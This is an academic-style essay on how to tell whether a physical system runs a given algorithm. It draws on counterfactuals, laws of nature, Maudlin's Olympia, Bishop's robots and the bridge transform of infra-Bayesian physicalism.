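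A limit on running time removes this obstacle, but the search can still be enormous. There are about 4 × 10^180 possible programs of exactly 600 bits, far too many to try one by one. Nobody has proved that all cleverer methods would fail too, although most computer scientists would expect the general problem to be intractable.

Separate components can also make a mapping more practical to check. A system of 300 binary components has about 2 × 10^90 states, so the agent can't test the mapping's strong conditionals one state at a time. But if each component depends on only two others, the agent can check 300 small tables instead.

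Even an agent that already had the right mapping could not always tell whether a world runs its algorithm. A universal world could contain a machine that starts the agent's program only if some other program halts. Because the halting problem has no general solution, no procedure can determine for every such world whether the agent's program ever runs there. An agent could limit its search to a fixed time and a fixed mapping length, but then a failed search would not prove that its algorithm is absent.

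## What do counterfactuals mean in a world that has only one history?

Most tests for implementation depend on claims about what a system would have done in states it never enters. The meaning of these claims is unclear in a deterministic world. In *Strong Determinism*, Chen (2022) calls a theory deterministic if any two worlds that obey its laws and agree at one time agree at all times. Suppose a register in such a world holds 1 at noon, and someone claims that a lamp would have gone out if the register had held 0. No world that obeys the same laws has the same morning and a 0 in the register at noon. *Counterfactuals in Branching Time* (2021) describes the same dilemma for human actions. If someone had acted otherwise, either the past would have been different or something would have broken a law of nature.

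### Two worlds with the same history

World A consists of two bits, S1 and S2. They start at (1,1) and follow the rule of the two-bit automaton, S1' = S1 XOR S2 and S2' = S1. World B also consists of two bits, but its law is a list with one state for each tick:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) |

B's list continues for as long as the world lasts, and the two histories agree at every tick. The state (0,0) never occurs, but A's rule specifies that it would lead to (0,0), while B's list has no entry for what would follow it. Chen considers theories of this kind, whose axioms give the locations of particles at different times. Nobody writes them down, because they would usually be extremely complicated.

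The list has to be B's law, because if it were on a tape inside the world, the tape would be part of the physical state, and A and B would no longer have the same history. The tape case is also easier to judge, since the machine reading the tape would print its next entry even if someone changed the two bits to (0,0). Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, holds that a system that merely replays a movie of the right activity implements no interesting computation. But he holds that a computer that looks up its current state in a huge table, and moves to the successor it finds there, does implement the automaton if it skips no steps. B's list differs from such a table because it has a line for every tick rather than for every state.

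### Four readings of "if"

On one reading, a counterfactual describes what would happen if the same laws applied to a different state. Hall's *Humean Reductionism About Laws Of Nature* divides the laws of a Newtonian world into a set of possible initial states and a rule for how each one evolves. Mallah's definition of implementation uses this reading, because it requires the physical laws to produce the right transitions from any initial state that the mapping covers. In World A, the only state that leads to (0,0) is (0,0) itself. For the bits to be (0,0) at tick 1, both would have to be 0 at tick 0, when in fact both were 1. In a larger world, changing one register at noon in this way changes the whole past at least slightly, and perhaps also the events that gave the register its input.

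An intervention changes a state without changing the history before it. We let World A run to (0,1) at tick 1, force S2 to 0, and apply the rule again, so the bits stay at (0,0). This requires a world whose parts can be reset separately and a law that still applies after we override it once. Causal models use the same idea. In World B, the result depends on how we treat the list. If each entry is a separate mechanism, the next state after the reset is (1,0), which is the wrong successor for the XOR automaton. If the whole list is a single law, the reset breaks it, and we have no law left to determine the next state.

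The philosopher David Lewis proposed that "if P, then Q" is true when Q holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which P holds. If our world is deterministic, he allowed those worlds to contain a "local miracle", a small violation of our laws that brings P about. Putnam's complaint that similarity is vague has some force in World A. Suppose that a miracle at tick 1 turns (0,1) into (0,0). In one possible world, the bits then follow the rule and stay at (0,0) forever. In another, a second miracle gives (1,0) at tick 2, and everything afterwards matches the actual history. Lewis ranked a long exact match above avoiding small miracles, so his standard seems to favour the second world, in which (0,0) does not lead to (0,0). He argued that getting back to the actual history would normally take a large miracle, because events leave many traces that would have to be removed, but a world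 of two bits has no such traces.

Chalmers avoids this ranking because he requires only that the transition be lawful. For World A, we can read the successor of (0,0) from the rule. But his answer assumes that we know the law, and World B's law gives (0,0) no successor.

The hypotheses in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* cover programs' outputs as well as physical states, so they allow another reading, in which we suppose a program had a different output. For example, take an agent that has not yet worked out what the XOR program gives for (1,1). Under a hypothesis based on World A, the state at tick 1 is whatever the program outputs, while under one based on World B, it is (0,1) regardless of the output. On this reading, the hypothesis must specify how physical states depend on computations, and the agent must be able to reason about outputs that are mathematically impossible.

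### Which part of a hypothesis is the law?

World B's law allows exactly one history. Chen calls such a theory strongly deterministic. On the standard reading of counterfactuals, a conditional is vacuously true if no lawful world satisfies its "if" clause. The state (0,0) never occurs in World B's history, so it is true both that (0,0) would lead to (0,0) and that it would lead to (1,1). If vacuous truths were enough for implementation, World B would implement every two-bit automaton that shares its history.

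Replacing counterfactuals with causes does not help, because, as *Counterfactual Computations or Generalized Causal Networks?* (2016) points out, people usually define a cause by what would have happened without it. Chen shows that under this definition, every event in a strongly deterministic world causes every other event. Mallah extends his criteria to physics without time in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, but he still requires that many possible physical states be consistent with the laws.

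World A can have the same problem. If we write "the world starts in (1,1)" as a second law, A also allows only one history, although the events in it haven't changed. Chen notes that anyone can do this to a deterministic theory. In a Newtonian world with N particles, the extra law would list 6N real numbers, so it would be a poor candidate for a law. But Chen considers one theory of this kind, the Everettian Wentaculus, both simple and realistic. In this version of many-worlds quantum theory, a simple law fixes the initial quantum state of the universe. An agent that accepted this theory could not ask what would follow lawfully from a different initial state.

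Chen suggests that one could accept the vacuous truths, allow "if" clauses that break the laws, or compare subsystems within the one history. For example, we could learn what a register would do if it held 0 by looking at similar registers that did hold 0. Such comparisons need a fixed interval, as Mallah's example of a digital clock shows. A three-bit clock counts from 0 to 7 and starts again, so it eventually gets from any number to any other. Suppose an automaton requires 0 to lead to 3 and 1 to lead to 2. The clock does both if we may wait three ticks in the first case and one in the second. Mallah requires the same waiting time for every state, and after three ticks a clock that started at 1 is at 4 instead of 2.

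So whether an automaton runs in a world can depend on how someone writes the hypothesis. Some differences in writing don't matter. For example, XOR gives the same successors whether we write it as a formula or as a four-line table. Hall makes a similar point about Newtonian mechanics, which some formulations describe without mentioning forces. For his purposes, only the histories a formulation allows matter. An agent could adopt this criterion and treat two texts as the same hypothesis if their laws allow the same histories. A and B would then be different hypotheses, because A's rule allows four histories, one from each starting state, and B's list allows one. To use this criterion, the agent needs hypotheses that separate the law from the initial state, which a bare program that prints the history doesn't do.

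Even then, evidence may not settle which law is correct. World C is like World A except that its rule replaces XOR with NAND, which gives 0 only if both bits are 1. Its history is also (1,1), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) and so on, but in C, (0,0) would lead to (1,0). If the agent's algorithm is the XOR automaton, it runs in A but not in C, and no observation could distinguish the two worlds.

A preference for short descriptions doesn't decide between the XOR and NAND rules, because they are about equally short. It counts against B's list, which needs two more bits per tick, or 2,000 bits for 1,000 ticks. But this history repeats, so a law such as "repeat (1,1), (0,1), (1,0)" is also short, and it gives no successor for (0,0) either. If the agent rules out C, it loses no predictions, since A predicts the same events. But the agent then gives this history less total weight relative to other histories,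 for a reason that no event could confirm or refute.

### Laws as real or as summaries

Whether the agent is entitled to do this depends on whether A, B and C really are different worlds. Mallah thinks counterfactuals are meaningful only if the laws of physics exist in their own right, as physical states do, and don't just summarise how states are related. On this view, the three worlds have the same events but different laws, and the XOR automaton runs only in A. Chen describes one such view, minimal primitivism, on which laws are basic facts that constrain what is possible. B's list could then be a law, although its complexity would be a reason to doubt that it is one.

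The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives an example from Michael Tooley that supports this side. A world has ten kinds of particles, so there are 55 possible pairings, and scientists have found a separate law for 54 of them. Particles of the remaining pair, X and Y, never meet. It seems reasonable to think that some law covers them too, but nothing that ever happens in that world settles which kind of event their meeting would produce. In worlds A and C, the state (0,0) plays the same role as the meeting of X and Y.

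In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) raises a related difficulty for conservation laws. An isolated crystal's energy never changes, but neither does the arrangement of its atoms, so we can't tell from the crystal's history that only the energy obeys a conservation law. An outside device could rearrange the atoms, but nothing could change the crystal's energy without an opposite change in energy elsewhere.

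Humeans, who take their name from David Hume, hold that laws merely describe how matter is distributed. According to *Laws of Physics* (2023), they think nothing enforces the patterns in nature. On this view, A, B and C are three descriptions of the same world. Humeans reply that examples like Tooley's mainly convince people who already think that laws govern events.

In Lewis's version of this view, the laws belong to whichever true system best balances simplicity and strength. For the two-bit history, XOR and NAND seem to tie. If so, there may be no fact about what would follow (0,0), and so none about whether the XOR automaton runs. The repeating law might even beat both, because it is just as simple and entails the whole history without a separate initial state. The conditionals would then be vacuous again. Hall points out that physicists value theories that allow many initial states.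 Newton's account of the solar system, for example, covers how the planets would have moved under other conditions as well as how they do move. Hall thinks Humeans have great difficulty explaining why this matters.

Lewis's balance also depends on the language in which we write the laws. If "F" applies to all and only the things in the actual world, then "Everything is F" is a very short law that entails every truth about that world. Lewis ruled this out by requiring laws to refer to natural properties, so an agent that used his account would have to know which properties are natural. On Roberts's account, whether something is a law depends on the theory under discussion, so "XOR is a law" could be true when we discuss A and false when we discuss C, even though A and C are the same world. This explains why both descriptions seem acceptable, but the agent still can't use it to determine whether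 its algorithm is running.

The Humean view works better in a richer world. If the world contained millions of pairs of bits and some started at (0,0), what happened to those pairs would favour either XOR or NAND. A laptop's registers are made of the same kinds of particles as everything else, so laws that summarise the rest of the world also cover register states that never occur. But whether a laptop runs a program then depends partly on distant events, because these help determine the laws. Mallah's view avoids this problem, but the agent has to accept differences between worlds that it could never observe.

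### States and changes outside the law

Although (0,0) never occurs in World A, the rule allows a world that has always been in that state. Under other rules, some states have no possible past. Suppose we replace XOR with AND, so that S1' = S1 AND S2 and S2' = S1. No state leads to (1,0), because S1 can become 1 only if both bits were 1, and in that case S2 becomes 1 too. An agent that considers only complete lawful histories can therefore ask about (1,0) at tick 0, but not at tick 5. This restriction makes no difference here, because the rule is the same at every tick. The agent can treat tick 5 as the start of a new history and find that (1,0) leads to (0,1).

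For other states, the laws specify no future. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force between two point particles grows without limit as they approach each other, so the theory gives no definite successor for two particles in the same place. If a mapping included such a state, the theory would not determine whether the strong conditional for that state is true.

An intervention can also break a conservation law. For example, forcing a memory cell from a low to a high voltage creates energy from nothing. Hall holds that the laws and the actual facts settle a counterfactual only if its "if" clause is compatible with the laws. In simple cases, the agent can avoid this problem by applying the law from the new state onward, since that state would be lawful in a world with slightly more energy.

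Interventions on electric charge are harder to define, because in classical electromagnetism the field around a charge must match the charge at every moment. If the agent adds electrons to the cell without changing the field, the result is not lawful even as an initial state. The agent could change the field as well, or it could move the electrons from elsewhere, such as the power supply. The two options leave the rest of the circuit in different conditions, so they may have different effects at the next tick. Deutsch proposes to express the laws of physics in terms of which changes can be caused. An agent might follow this idea by allowing only interventions that some physical device could carry out, but it would still have to choose the device.

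The phrase "if the register had held 0" is also ambiguous, because it specifies only a voltage, which an enormous number of arrangements of electrons and atoms could produce. A deterministic law gives a successor for each arrangement, but not for the voltage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million arrangements count as 0 and 999,999 of them produce the right next state. In the remaining one, a chance concentration of heat flips a neighbouring cell. Hall expects laws to settle only counterfactuals that are determinate enough to be true or false, and not, for instance, what Caesar would have done if he had been in charge in Korea.

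The agent could pick the arrangement that differs least from the actual one, but it would need the similarity ranking that Chalmers wanted to avoid. If the conditional has to hold for all arrangements, one arrangement that gives the wrong result disqualifies the register. Mallah lets a mapping leave out some physical states, so the agent could exclude that arrangement. But the agent could also exclude half a million such arrangements, and the register would pass even though it works only half the time.

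The agent could avoid this by requiring the right result from only most arrangements, as Chalmers would perhaps allow. But positions and velocities can vary continuously, so there may be infinitely many arrangements, and the agent then needs a way to measure what share of them gives the right result. In classical mechanics, volume in the space of possible states is a natural measure, because a set of states keeps the same volume as the states evolve. A world hypothesis with unfamiliar physics may not have a natural measure.

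## Which situations must the counterfactuals cover?

A strong conditional requires the system to make the right transition no matter how it got into its state, but every computer stops working in some circumstances. A laptop won't compute correctly at 500 °C, under water or with a flat battery. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to choose the background conditions, the circumstances we hold fixed when we ask what a system would have done.

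Chalmers left open which situations the counterfactuals must cover. His definition requires the right transition, "perhaps with some restriction ruling out extraordinary environmental circumstances; perhaps not". He also did not decide whether the transition must occur in all situations or only in most.

### All, most or normal

If the conditional must hold in all circumstances, laptops fail the test, and so do Chalmers's clock and dial, because none of them would keep working next to an exploding star. The unrestricted test would block the triviality results, but it would also rule out every computer, and an agent would find no physical system that runs its algorithm.

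If the counterfactuals must hold in "most circumstances", we need a way to count circumstances. A laptop works between roughly 0 and 40 °C, a tiny part of the range of temperatures that matter can have, so it fails this requirement if every possible temperature counts equally. It meets the requirement if we weight temperatures by how often they occur around laptops, but then we must already know which objects are laptops.

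A manual usually specifies a laptop's normal conditions, but a world hypothesis has no manual. The agent could instead hold the surroundings exactly as they were at each moment. Putnam's omniscient being did this with the weather, and it makes the rock's passage from s3 to s4 at 12:03 look lawful. But it doesn't restore the whole theorem, because the rock's state a also includes s1, and a rock in s1 under the 12:03 weather might go into any state.

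A better rule might combine every state of the system with every background condition that the system actually encounters during some period. An office laptop would have to work at each temperature between, say, 18 and 26 °C. The rock in s3 would have to go into b in the weather of 12:05 as well as that of 12:03, and we have no reason to think it would. This rule uses only facts in the world hypothesis, but whether a system satisfies it depends on the period. If the owner drops the laptop in a lake during that period, the laptop doesn't satisfy the rule. If the period lasts one second, the conditions hardly vary and the rule requires very little.

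### An adder with a cut wire

The range of inputs raises the same problem. Suppose a circuit adds two numbers from 0 to 3, each written as two bits. The low stage adds the two right-hand bits. If both are 1, it sends a carry along a wire to the high stage, which adds the left-hand bits and the carry. Someone has cut this wire, and the high stage treats a dead wire as 0. The answer is therefore 2 too small whenever both numbers are odd, so 1 + 3 gives 2. But the circuit is used in a shop that sells shoes only in pairs, so its inputs are always 0 or 2 and its answers have always been correct.

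| Inputs the test covers | Does the circuit add? |
|---|---|
| All 16 pairs of numbers | No |
| More than half of the pairs | Yes, because 12 of the 16 are right |
| At least 90% of the pairs | No |
| Pairs of even numbers only | Yes |

Under the strictest test, the circuit implements the rule "add, then subtract 2 if both numbers are odd". Under the most lenient test, it implements every rule that assigns a three-bit answer to each of the 16 pairs and agrees with addition on the four pairs the shop uses. There are about 69 billion such rules, including addition and the rule above. If we narrow the range further, to the inputs of a single run, only the trace matters, as in Putnam's proof.

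Assuming intact wiring is riskier than assuming room temperature. The cut adder would add 1 and 3 correctly if its wiring were intact, so a test that assumes intact wiring would count it as an adder. The test would also count a box of loose parts, since they would add if someone wired them together. The agent should therefore take the inside of a system as it is and assume normal conditions only for the surroundings.

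*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* sets a strict standard for a system's internal components. A system has "full counterfactual sensitivity" only if all its components can operate as designed on any valid input. Under this standard, a broken spare wire would disqualify the adder even if no output ever depended on it. The terms "as designed" and "valid" also refer to a designer. If one rarely used instruction is faulty on the machine that runs an agent, then by this standard there is no agent in that world, even though everything the agent has seen and done there is exactly what its algorithm prescribes.

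### A wire that breaks only when it is needed

Suppose someone repairs the wire but puts a blade beside it. If a sensor detects that the two right-hand bits are both 1, the blade cuts the wire before the carry arrives. This never happens in the shop. Every part of the adder is in the same condition as in a sound one, yet if it received 1 and 3, it would output 2.

Philosophers who study dispositions, such as fragility, call a device like the blade a fink. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, explains that a fink destroys an object's internal structure, so the object loses its disposition the moment something triggers it. An antidote instead interferes with the chain of events between the trigger and the result, as a device would if it left the wire whole but cancelled the carry pulse on its way.

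Whether the adder with the blade adds depends on where we draw its boundary. If the blade is part of the system, the system gets 1 + 3 wrong, but if it is part of the surroundings, we can call it abnormal and say that the circuit adds. In the opposite case, a wire is cut, and a robot beside it would solder the ends together whenever a carry was coming. The robot has never moved, but its presence makes all the counterfactuals about addition true, even though no signal could pass along the wire as it is now.

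### Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, built a thought experiment from machinery of this kind. He begins with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs a program by reading and changing a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. He then looks for the machine that could run the same program on one particular set of starting values with the least activity.

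A mailing-list post, *Re: Implementation*, supplies a small program on which to try this. The program has two locations, L0 and L1. It replaces L0 with L0 NAND L1 and sets L1 to 0. If L0 starts at 0 and L1 at 1, the run is:

| Step | State | Location | Contents | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S0 | L0 | 0 | Move right |
| 1 | S1 | L1 | 1 | Write 0 |
| 2 | S2 | L1 | 0 | Move left |
| 3 | S3 | L0 | 0 | Write 1 |
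| 4 | S7 | L0 | 1 | Stop |

Maudlin's lazy machine is called Olympia. For this run, we would build it as follows:

1. Set out five troughs in a row, one for each step. Troughs 0, 3 and 4 all stand for L0, so connect them with pipes that keep their contents the same. Connect troughs 1 and 2, which stand for L1, in the same way.
2. Add an arm that travels along the row once. It drains trough 1, fills trough 3 and leaves the others alone. The arm reads nothing and would do the same whatever the troughs held.
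3. Put a float in each trough and latch it at the height that the water will have when the arm arrives on this run. The arm releases each latch as it passes. On this run, the floats are already at the right height, so none of them moves.
4. Beside each trough, put a complete copy of Klara in the state for that step, with a wooden block jammed between its gears. Run a chain from the float to the block. If a float moves, it pulls out the block, that copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops.

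Maudlin counts Olympia as in state S2 if the arm is passing trough 2 or a working copy of Klara is in S2. If L0 had started at 1, the float in trough 0 would have risen, and the first copy of Klara would have computed 1 NAND 1 as 0. Olympia therefore satisfies every line of Klara's machine table, but the arm alone doesn't, because it does the same thing on every input.

Now suppose that running a certain program on certain data gives the machine a toothache. Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

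- Anything that runs the program on those data has the toothache.
- Nothing has the toothache unless it performs a nontrivial computation.
- Whether a system has the toothache during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

The first claim implies that Olympia has the toothache, and the second implies that the arm alone does not. But the copies of Klara never move during the run, so the physical activity is the same with or without them. The third claim therefore implies that removing them makes no difference to the toothache. Maudlin keeps the third claim and concludes that running a program can't be sufficient for consciousness.

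The difference can be much smaller than a row of missing machines. Suppose a thin metal plate hangs between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara without touching anything. If a wooden block came out, the gears would jam against the plate, so Olympia no longer satisfies the counterfactuals. In Schrenk's terms, the plate resembles an antidote, because it leaves the copy of Klara intact and would stop the sequence only after it had begun. Rust in the chains could have the same effect. On the day they become too weak to pull out a block, the toothache should stop, although every movement in the machine is the same as the day before.

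A defender of computational theories might reply that different counterfactuals amount to different physical activity. Maudlin answers that removing pins from a pinball table can change where the ball would have gone after a different push, but if the ball never comes near those pins, it still follows the same path for the same reasons. He also imagines perfect recordings of every neuron in a person's brain during two periods. The recordings match, but between the two periods someone cut a connection that played no part in either. On the computational view, the person might have been conscious only during the first period, which Maudlin sees no reason to accept.

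### Bishop's robots

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues by removing machinery instead of adding it. He supposes that a robot, R1, has experiences because of the program it runs. R1 looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. A second robot, R2, goes through the same computational states by Putnam's construction, so it would go through them whatever it saw.

Bishop turns robot R1 into robot R2 in small steps. At each point where the program could have branched, he deletes a transition that the red square doesn't trigger. If R1 sees red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must change at some step. But each step removes only a transition the robot was never going to make, so Bishop concludes that both robots have the same experience.

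The deletions are easy to count in a machine that Bishop takes from Turing, a wheel with three positions that advances once a second unless a brake is on. Its table has three transitions for "brake off" and three for "brake on". If nobody ever uses the brake, we can delete the "brake on" transitions one at a time until only a simple clock is left. The machine fails at the first deletion if the test requires the whole table, but if the test requires only most of it, the point of failure depends on where someone has set the threshold.

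Chalmers objects that R2 merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that R1 can become just as insensitive without any change to its program. Suppose a fault freezes the memory that holds R1's camera image, so that it always contains a red square. The program receives the same numbers as before, and Bishop thinks the experience must be the same.

Bishop's comparison shows that a system can still run its program when it is cut off from its surroundings, but not that it can do so after the program's unused branches are deleted. If someone changed the numbers in the frozen memory, R1's program would still respond correctly, whereas R2 would carry on as before. Chalmers's person who is blind, deaf and paralysed is in the same position as R1.

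### Consciousness and computation

Maudlin's conclusion is about consciousness. He accepts that Olympia runs the program while the chains are sound and the plates are absent, because he thinks being programmed is just having the right dispositions. *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) points out that he even presupposes that suitable counterfactual restrictions prevent trivial implementations. Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations.

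Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, summarise the worry as a mismatch between computation, which depends on what could have happened, and consciousness, which seems to depend only on what does happen. They cite the philosopher Colin Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not ones that would have stayed idle. They add that not everyone shares this intuition. Under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, inactive elements matter too.

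Maudlin's third claim is easier to reject if the question is only whether an algorithm is running. A bridge can be strong enough for a ten-tonne lorry even if none ever crosses it, and implementing a machine table may be a similar property. But a run, like a toothache, starts and stops at particular times. Maudlin notices a similar difficulty with intelligence, since Olympia would solve a problem intelligently without the plates but stupidly with them, while making exactly the same movements.

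### Replies that discount idle machinery

Barnes replies to Maudlin in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that Olympia doesn't compute, because the input must be an active cause of the computational activity. The arm drains trough 1 because someone built it to do so, not because trough 1 is full. If Olympia never ran the program, the plates and the rust make no difference to whether it computes.

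Much depends on what counts as "active". When the arm releases the latch at trough 1, the water holds up the float. Without the water, the float would drop, a copy of Klara would take over, and the arm would stop. The arm's progress therefore depends on the input, and the water exerts a force on the float. Barnes would need to explain why this is the wrong kind of cause. Many ordinary processors similarly predict the result of a test and start on the instructions that would follow. If the prediction is right, the actual result only confirms what they have already done. A rule strict enough to exclude Olympia might also exclude these processors whenever they predict correctly.

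Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues that a system can implement a program running on some inputs but not on others. On his account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the program. The shop's circuit would then implement addition running on 2 and 2 but not on 1 and 3, which is a sensible result. Bishop's partly dismantled robots could all run their program on the red square, and nobody would need spare copies of Klara.

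The account must still exclude the bare arm, which makes the right changes on the right run. We could do this by requiring each working part to have the right dispositions. The adder's high stage would have given a different result if one of its own inputs had been different, but nothing the arm does varies with the water.

The cut wire shows how hard it is to say which parts are working, because the answer can depend on a choice of voltages that should make no difference to which algorithm is running. When the shop adds 2 and 2, an intact wire would carry a 0 as a low voltage. A dead wire has the same effect, so the wire seems idle. But if an engineer built the same adder with a high voltage for 0, the wire would be live whenever there was no carry, and cutting it would make 2 + 2 come out as 6. As Campero and colleagues observe, a 0 carries information, and so does an artificial neuron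 that doesn't fire.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require the relevant structure to be intrinsic to the system. In particular, a part that supports a counterfactual must also help to produce the system's present state. Their example has two registers, x and y, and an input u:

x' = y

y' = x XOR u

The machine reads and rewrites register y at every tick, so the part that would respond to an intervention is also active on the actual run, unlike Olympia's blocked copies of Klara. Kanai and Ma call the arm the idle part, but this must be a slip, since the arm does everything that Olympia does on that run.

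They claim that idle parts fail two conditions in their definition of an intrinsic grouping of physical states. Interventions must lead to systematic, lawful changes, and the structure must stay the same when we rename the variables. But the blocked copies seem to meet both conditions. If someone fills trough 0, its float rises and the first copy starts, which is a lawful change. Renaming the troughs doesn't change the structure. So the requirement that parts be active has to be an extra condition.

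That extra condition excludes too much. Every part of the two-register machine works at every tick, but most programs include instructions for cases that don't arise. A laptop stores instructions for both results of a test but reads only the set for the result it gets. The unread instructions support counterfactuals just as the blocked copies of Klara do, and overwriting them has the same effect as hanging up Maudlin's plates. If idle parts don't count, a laptop would hardly ever count as running its whole program.

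### Can idle parts decide where an agent is?

Suppose an agent whose algorithm is Klara's program is considering two possible worlds, W1 and W2. Each contains an Olympia and no other running machine, but only the Olympia in W2 has metal plates. The agent initially gives the two hypotheses equal weight, then receives the inputs 0 and 1, which are the contents of L0 and L1 in both worlds. If the test covers all inputs, the algorithm runs only in W1, so the agent rules out W2. It becomes certain that there are no plates between gears that have never moved, although no signal from those gears could have reached it.

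The agent could defend this conclusion by saying that it inferred the absence of plates from its own existence, so it needed no signal. But suppose the program is large enough to reason about plates and to write its conclusion in the troughs. The arm makes the same movements in W1 and W2, so it writes "there are no plates" in both, and in W2 this is false. The agent has to insist that nobody drew that conclusion in W2. This is consistent but hard to accept, because it makes whether anyone drew the conclusion depend on a piece of metal that touches nothing.

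Following Klein, the agent could instead ask whether a system runs its algorithm on the inputs received so far, and require the right dispositions only from the parts at work. Olympia would fail this test in both worlds because its arm responds to nothing, and the plates would be irrelevant. The agent would also stop ruling out worlds because of faults it had never encountered. But it would need an objective way to identify the parts at work, and the two versions of the carry wire make that difficult.

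It would also have to accept that its algorithm can stop running in a machine that hasn't changed. If the shop's circuit were part of the agent's hardware, the algorithm would run there as long as the shop sold shoes in pairs. It would stop when the circuit first had to add 1 and 1, even though someone had cut the wire years before.

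## Can an agent find itself by asking what depends on its program's output?

In the tests so far, we suppose that some physical part of a system changes and ask what would happen next. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, we suppose instead that a program's output changes. Kosoy told Filan, roughly, that we can compare what the physical world would look like if the program output 0 with what it would look like if the program output 1. If the world would look completely different in the two cases, it is running the program. If it would look the same, the agent can't be sure that the program is running.

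An agent can use this test without deciding which voltage means 1 or what would happen if someone reset a register. But the agent has to consider outputs that its program mathematically cannot produce, which Kosoy and Appel handle by treating the output as something the agent doesn't know yet.

### Joint beliefs about programs and physics

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. Kosoy and Appel define

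Γ = Σ^R

Each element of Γ is a list of one output for every program. If there are two programs and each outputs 0 or 1, Γ contains the four lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Only one list is correct, but an agent that hasn't worked out the outputs doesn't know which. Some programs never stop and so have no output, but Kosoy told Filan that the lists can assign them one anyway, because the agent will never see evidence against it.

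Φ is the set of possible physical states, where a state can be the whole history of a world. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one hypothesis might describe tennis balls and another quantum fields.

A hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a list from Γ and x is a physical state from Φ. It contains the kind of knowledge held by someone who runs a program on a reliable computer and knows that the program's output will match the number that appears on the screen, even if they know neither in advance.

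Θ is a set of probability assignments over the pairs, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent would use a single probability distribution. The assignments aren't weighted by likelihood, which is called Knightian uncertainty. If the agent knows nothing about a bit, it keeps every probability from 0 to 1. It judges each action by the assignment that gives the greatest expected loss, so it expects to lose whether it bets on 0 or 1.

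Kosoy uses sets because an agent inside the world can't have an exact model of everything. Suppose the even-numbered bits in a sequence follow a pattern, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent has considered. A Bayesian that treats the odd bits as coin flips may be wrong about them, and this error can prevent it from learning the pattern in the even bits. A set of assignments can describe the even bits and leave the odd ones unspecified.

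The numbers in an assignment may add up to less than 1, and if Θ contains an assignment, it also contains every smaller one. This lets the agent discard some cases without rescaling the rest. Θ also contains every mixture of its assignments.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform, Br, turns Θ into a belief about triples (y, α, x). The new item, α, is the set of lists from Γ that the physical state leaves open. If every list in α gives a program the same output, the program is running. If some lists in α give it 0 and others give it 1, nothing in the physical world depends on which is correct, so the program isn't running.

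An assignment θ on these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. θ(y, α, x) = 0 unless y ∈ α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the assignment θ_s belongs to Θ, where θ_s(y′, x) is the sum of θ(y, α, x) over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

In words, the correct list must be among those that the physical state leaves open. If we replace the correct list with any other and keep the physical state as it was, the result must be something the agent already considered possible. We discard cases where the replacement isn't in α.

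### One program in three cases

Suppose there is only one program, with output 0 or 1, and the physical state is a single record that is also 0 or 1. Then α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. The program is running if α is {0} or {1}.

In the first case, the agent knows that the record always equals the output, but not what the output is. Θ allows the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), with the output written first. If the program were not running, we could have the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0). If we replace the output with 1, we keep the case because {0, 1} contains 1, and we get the pair (1, 0). Θ doesn't allow that pair, so the triple fails. The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes because {0} doesn't contain 1, so we discard the case when we replace the output with 1. The same reasoning applies when the record is 1, so the program must be running.

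Now suppose the record is 0 whatever the output. Θ then allows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) passes this time, because replacing the output with 1 gives (1, 0), which Θ allows. So the program need not be running. But (0, {0}, 0) also passes, so the transform doesn't rule out that the program is running.

Suppose the record is again 0 whatever the output, but the agent is already certain that the output is 1. Θ allows only (1, 0). The triple (1, {0, 1}, 0) fails because replacing the output with 0 gives (0, 0), which the agent has ruled out. Only (1, {1}, 0) passes, so the program counts as running in every world the agent considers, although the record does not depend on the program.

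| What the agent believes | Pairs allowed | Possible α | Is the program running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record equals the output | (0, 0), (1, 1) | {0} or {1} | Yes |
| The record is 0 whatever the output | (0, 0), (1, 0) | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} | Not necessarily |
| The output is 1 and the record is 0 | (1, 0) | {1} | Yes |

Ordinary probabilities lead to nearly the same result as certainty. Suppose the record is always 0 and the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2. Let u be the weight that an assignment puts on "not running", and let p and q be the weights it puts on α = {0} and α = {1}. If we replace every output with 0, the pair (0, 0) gets weight u + p, which can't exceed 1/2. Replacing every output with 1 shows that u + q can't exceed 1/2 either. So 2u + p + q is at most 1, and if the weights add up to 1, u must be 0. Assignments whose weights add up to less than 1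 can still put up to 1/2 on "not running", but no full probability distribution can put any weight on it, which is why the theory needs Knightian uncertainty.

A record can also depend on the output imperfectly. If it matches the output 90% of the time, it behaves as if it copied the output 80% of the time and was set at random the other 20%. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest weight the transform allows for "not running" here is the overlap between the two distributions of records, which is 0.2. That weight may be too high if the computer always runs the program correctly but a faulty printer sometimes misprints the answer. If Φ also includes the computer's memory, the overlap disappears.

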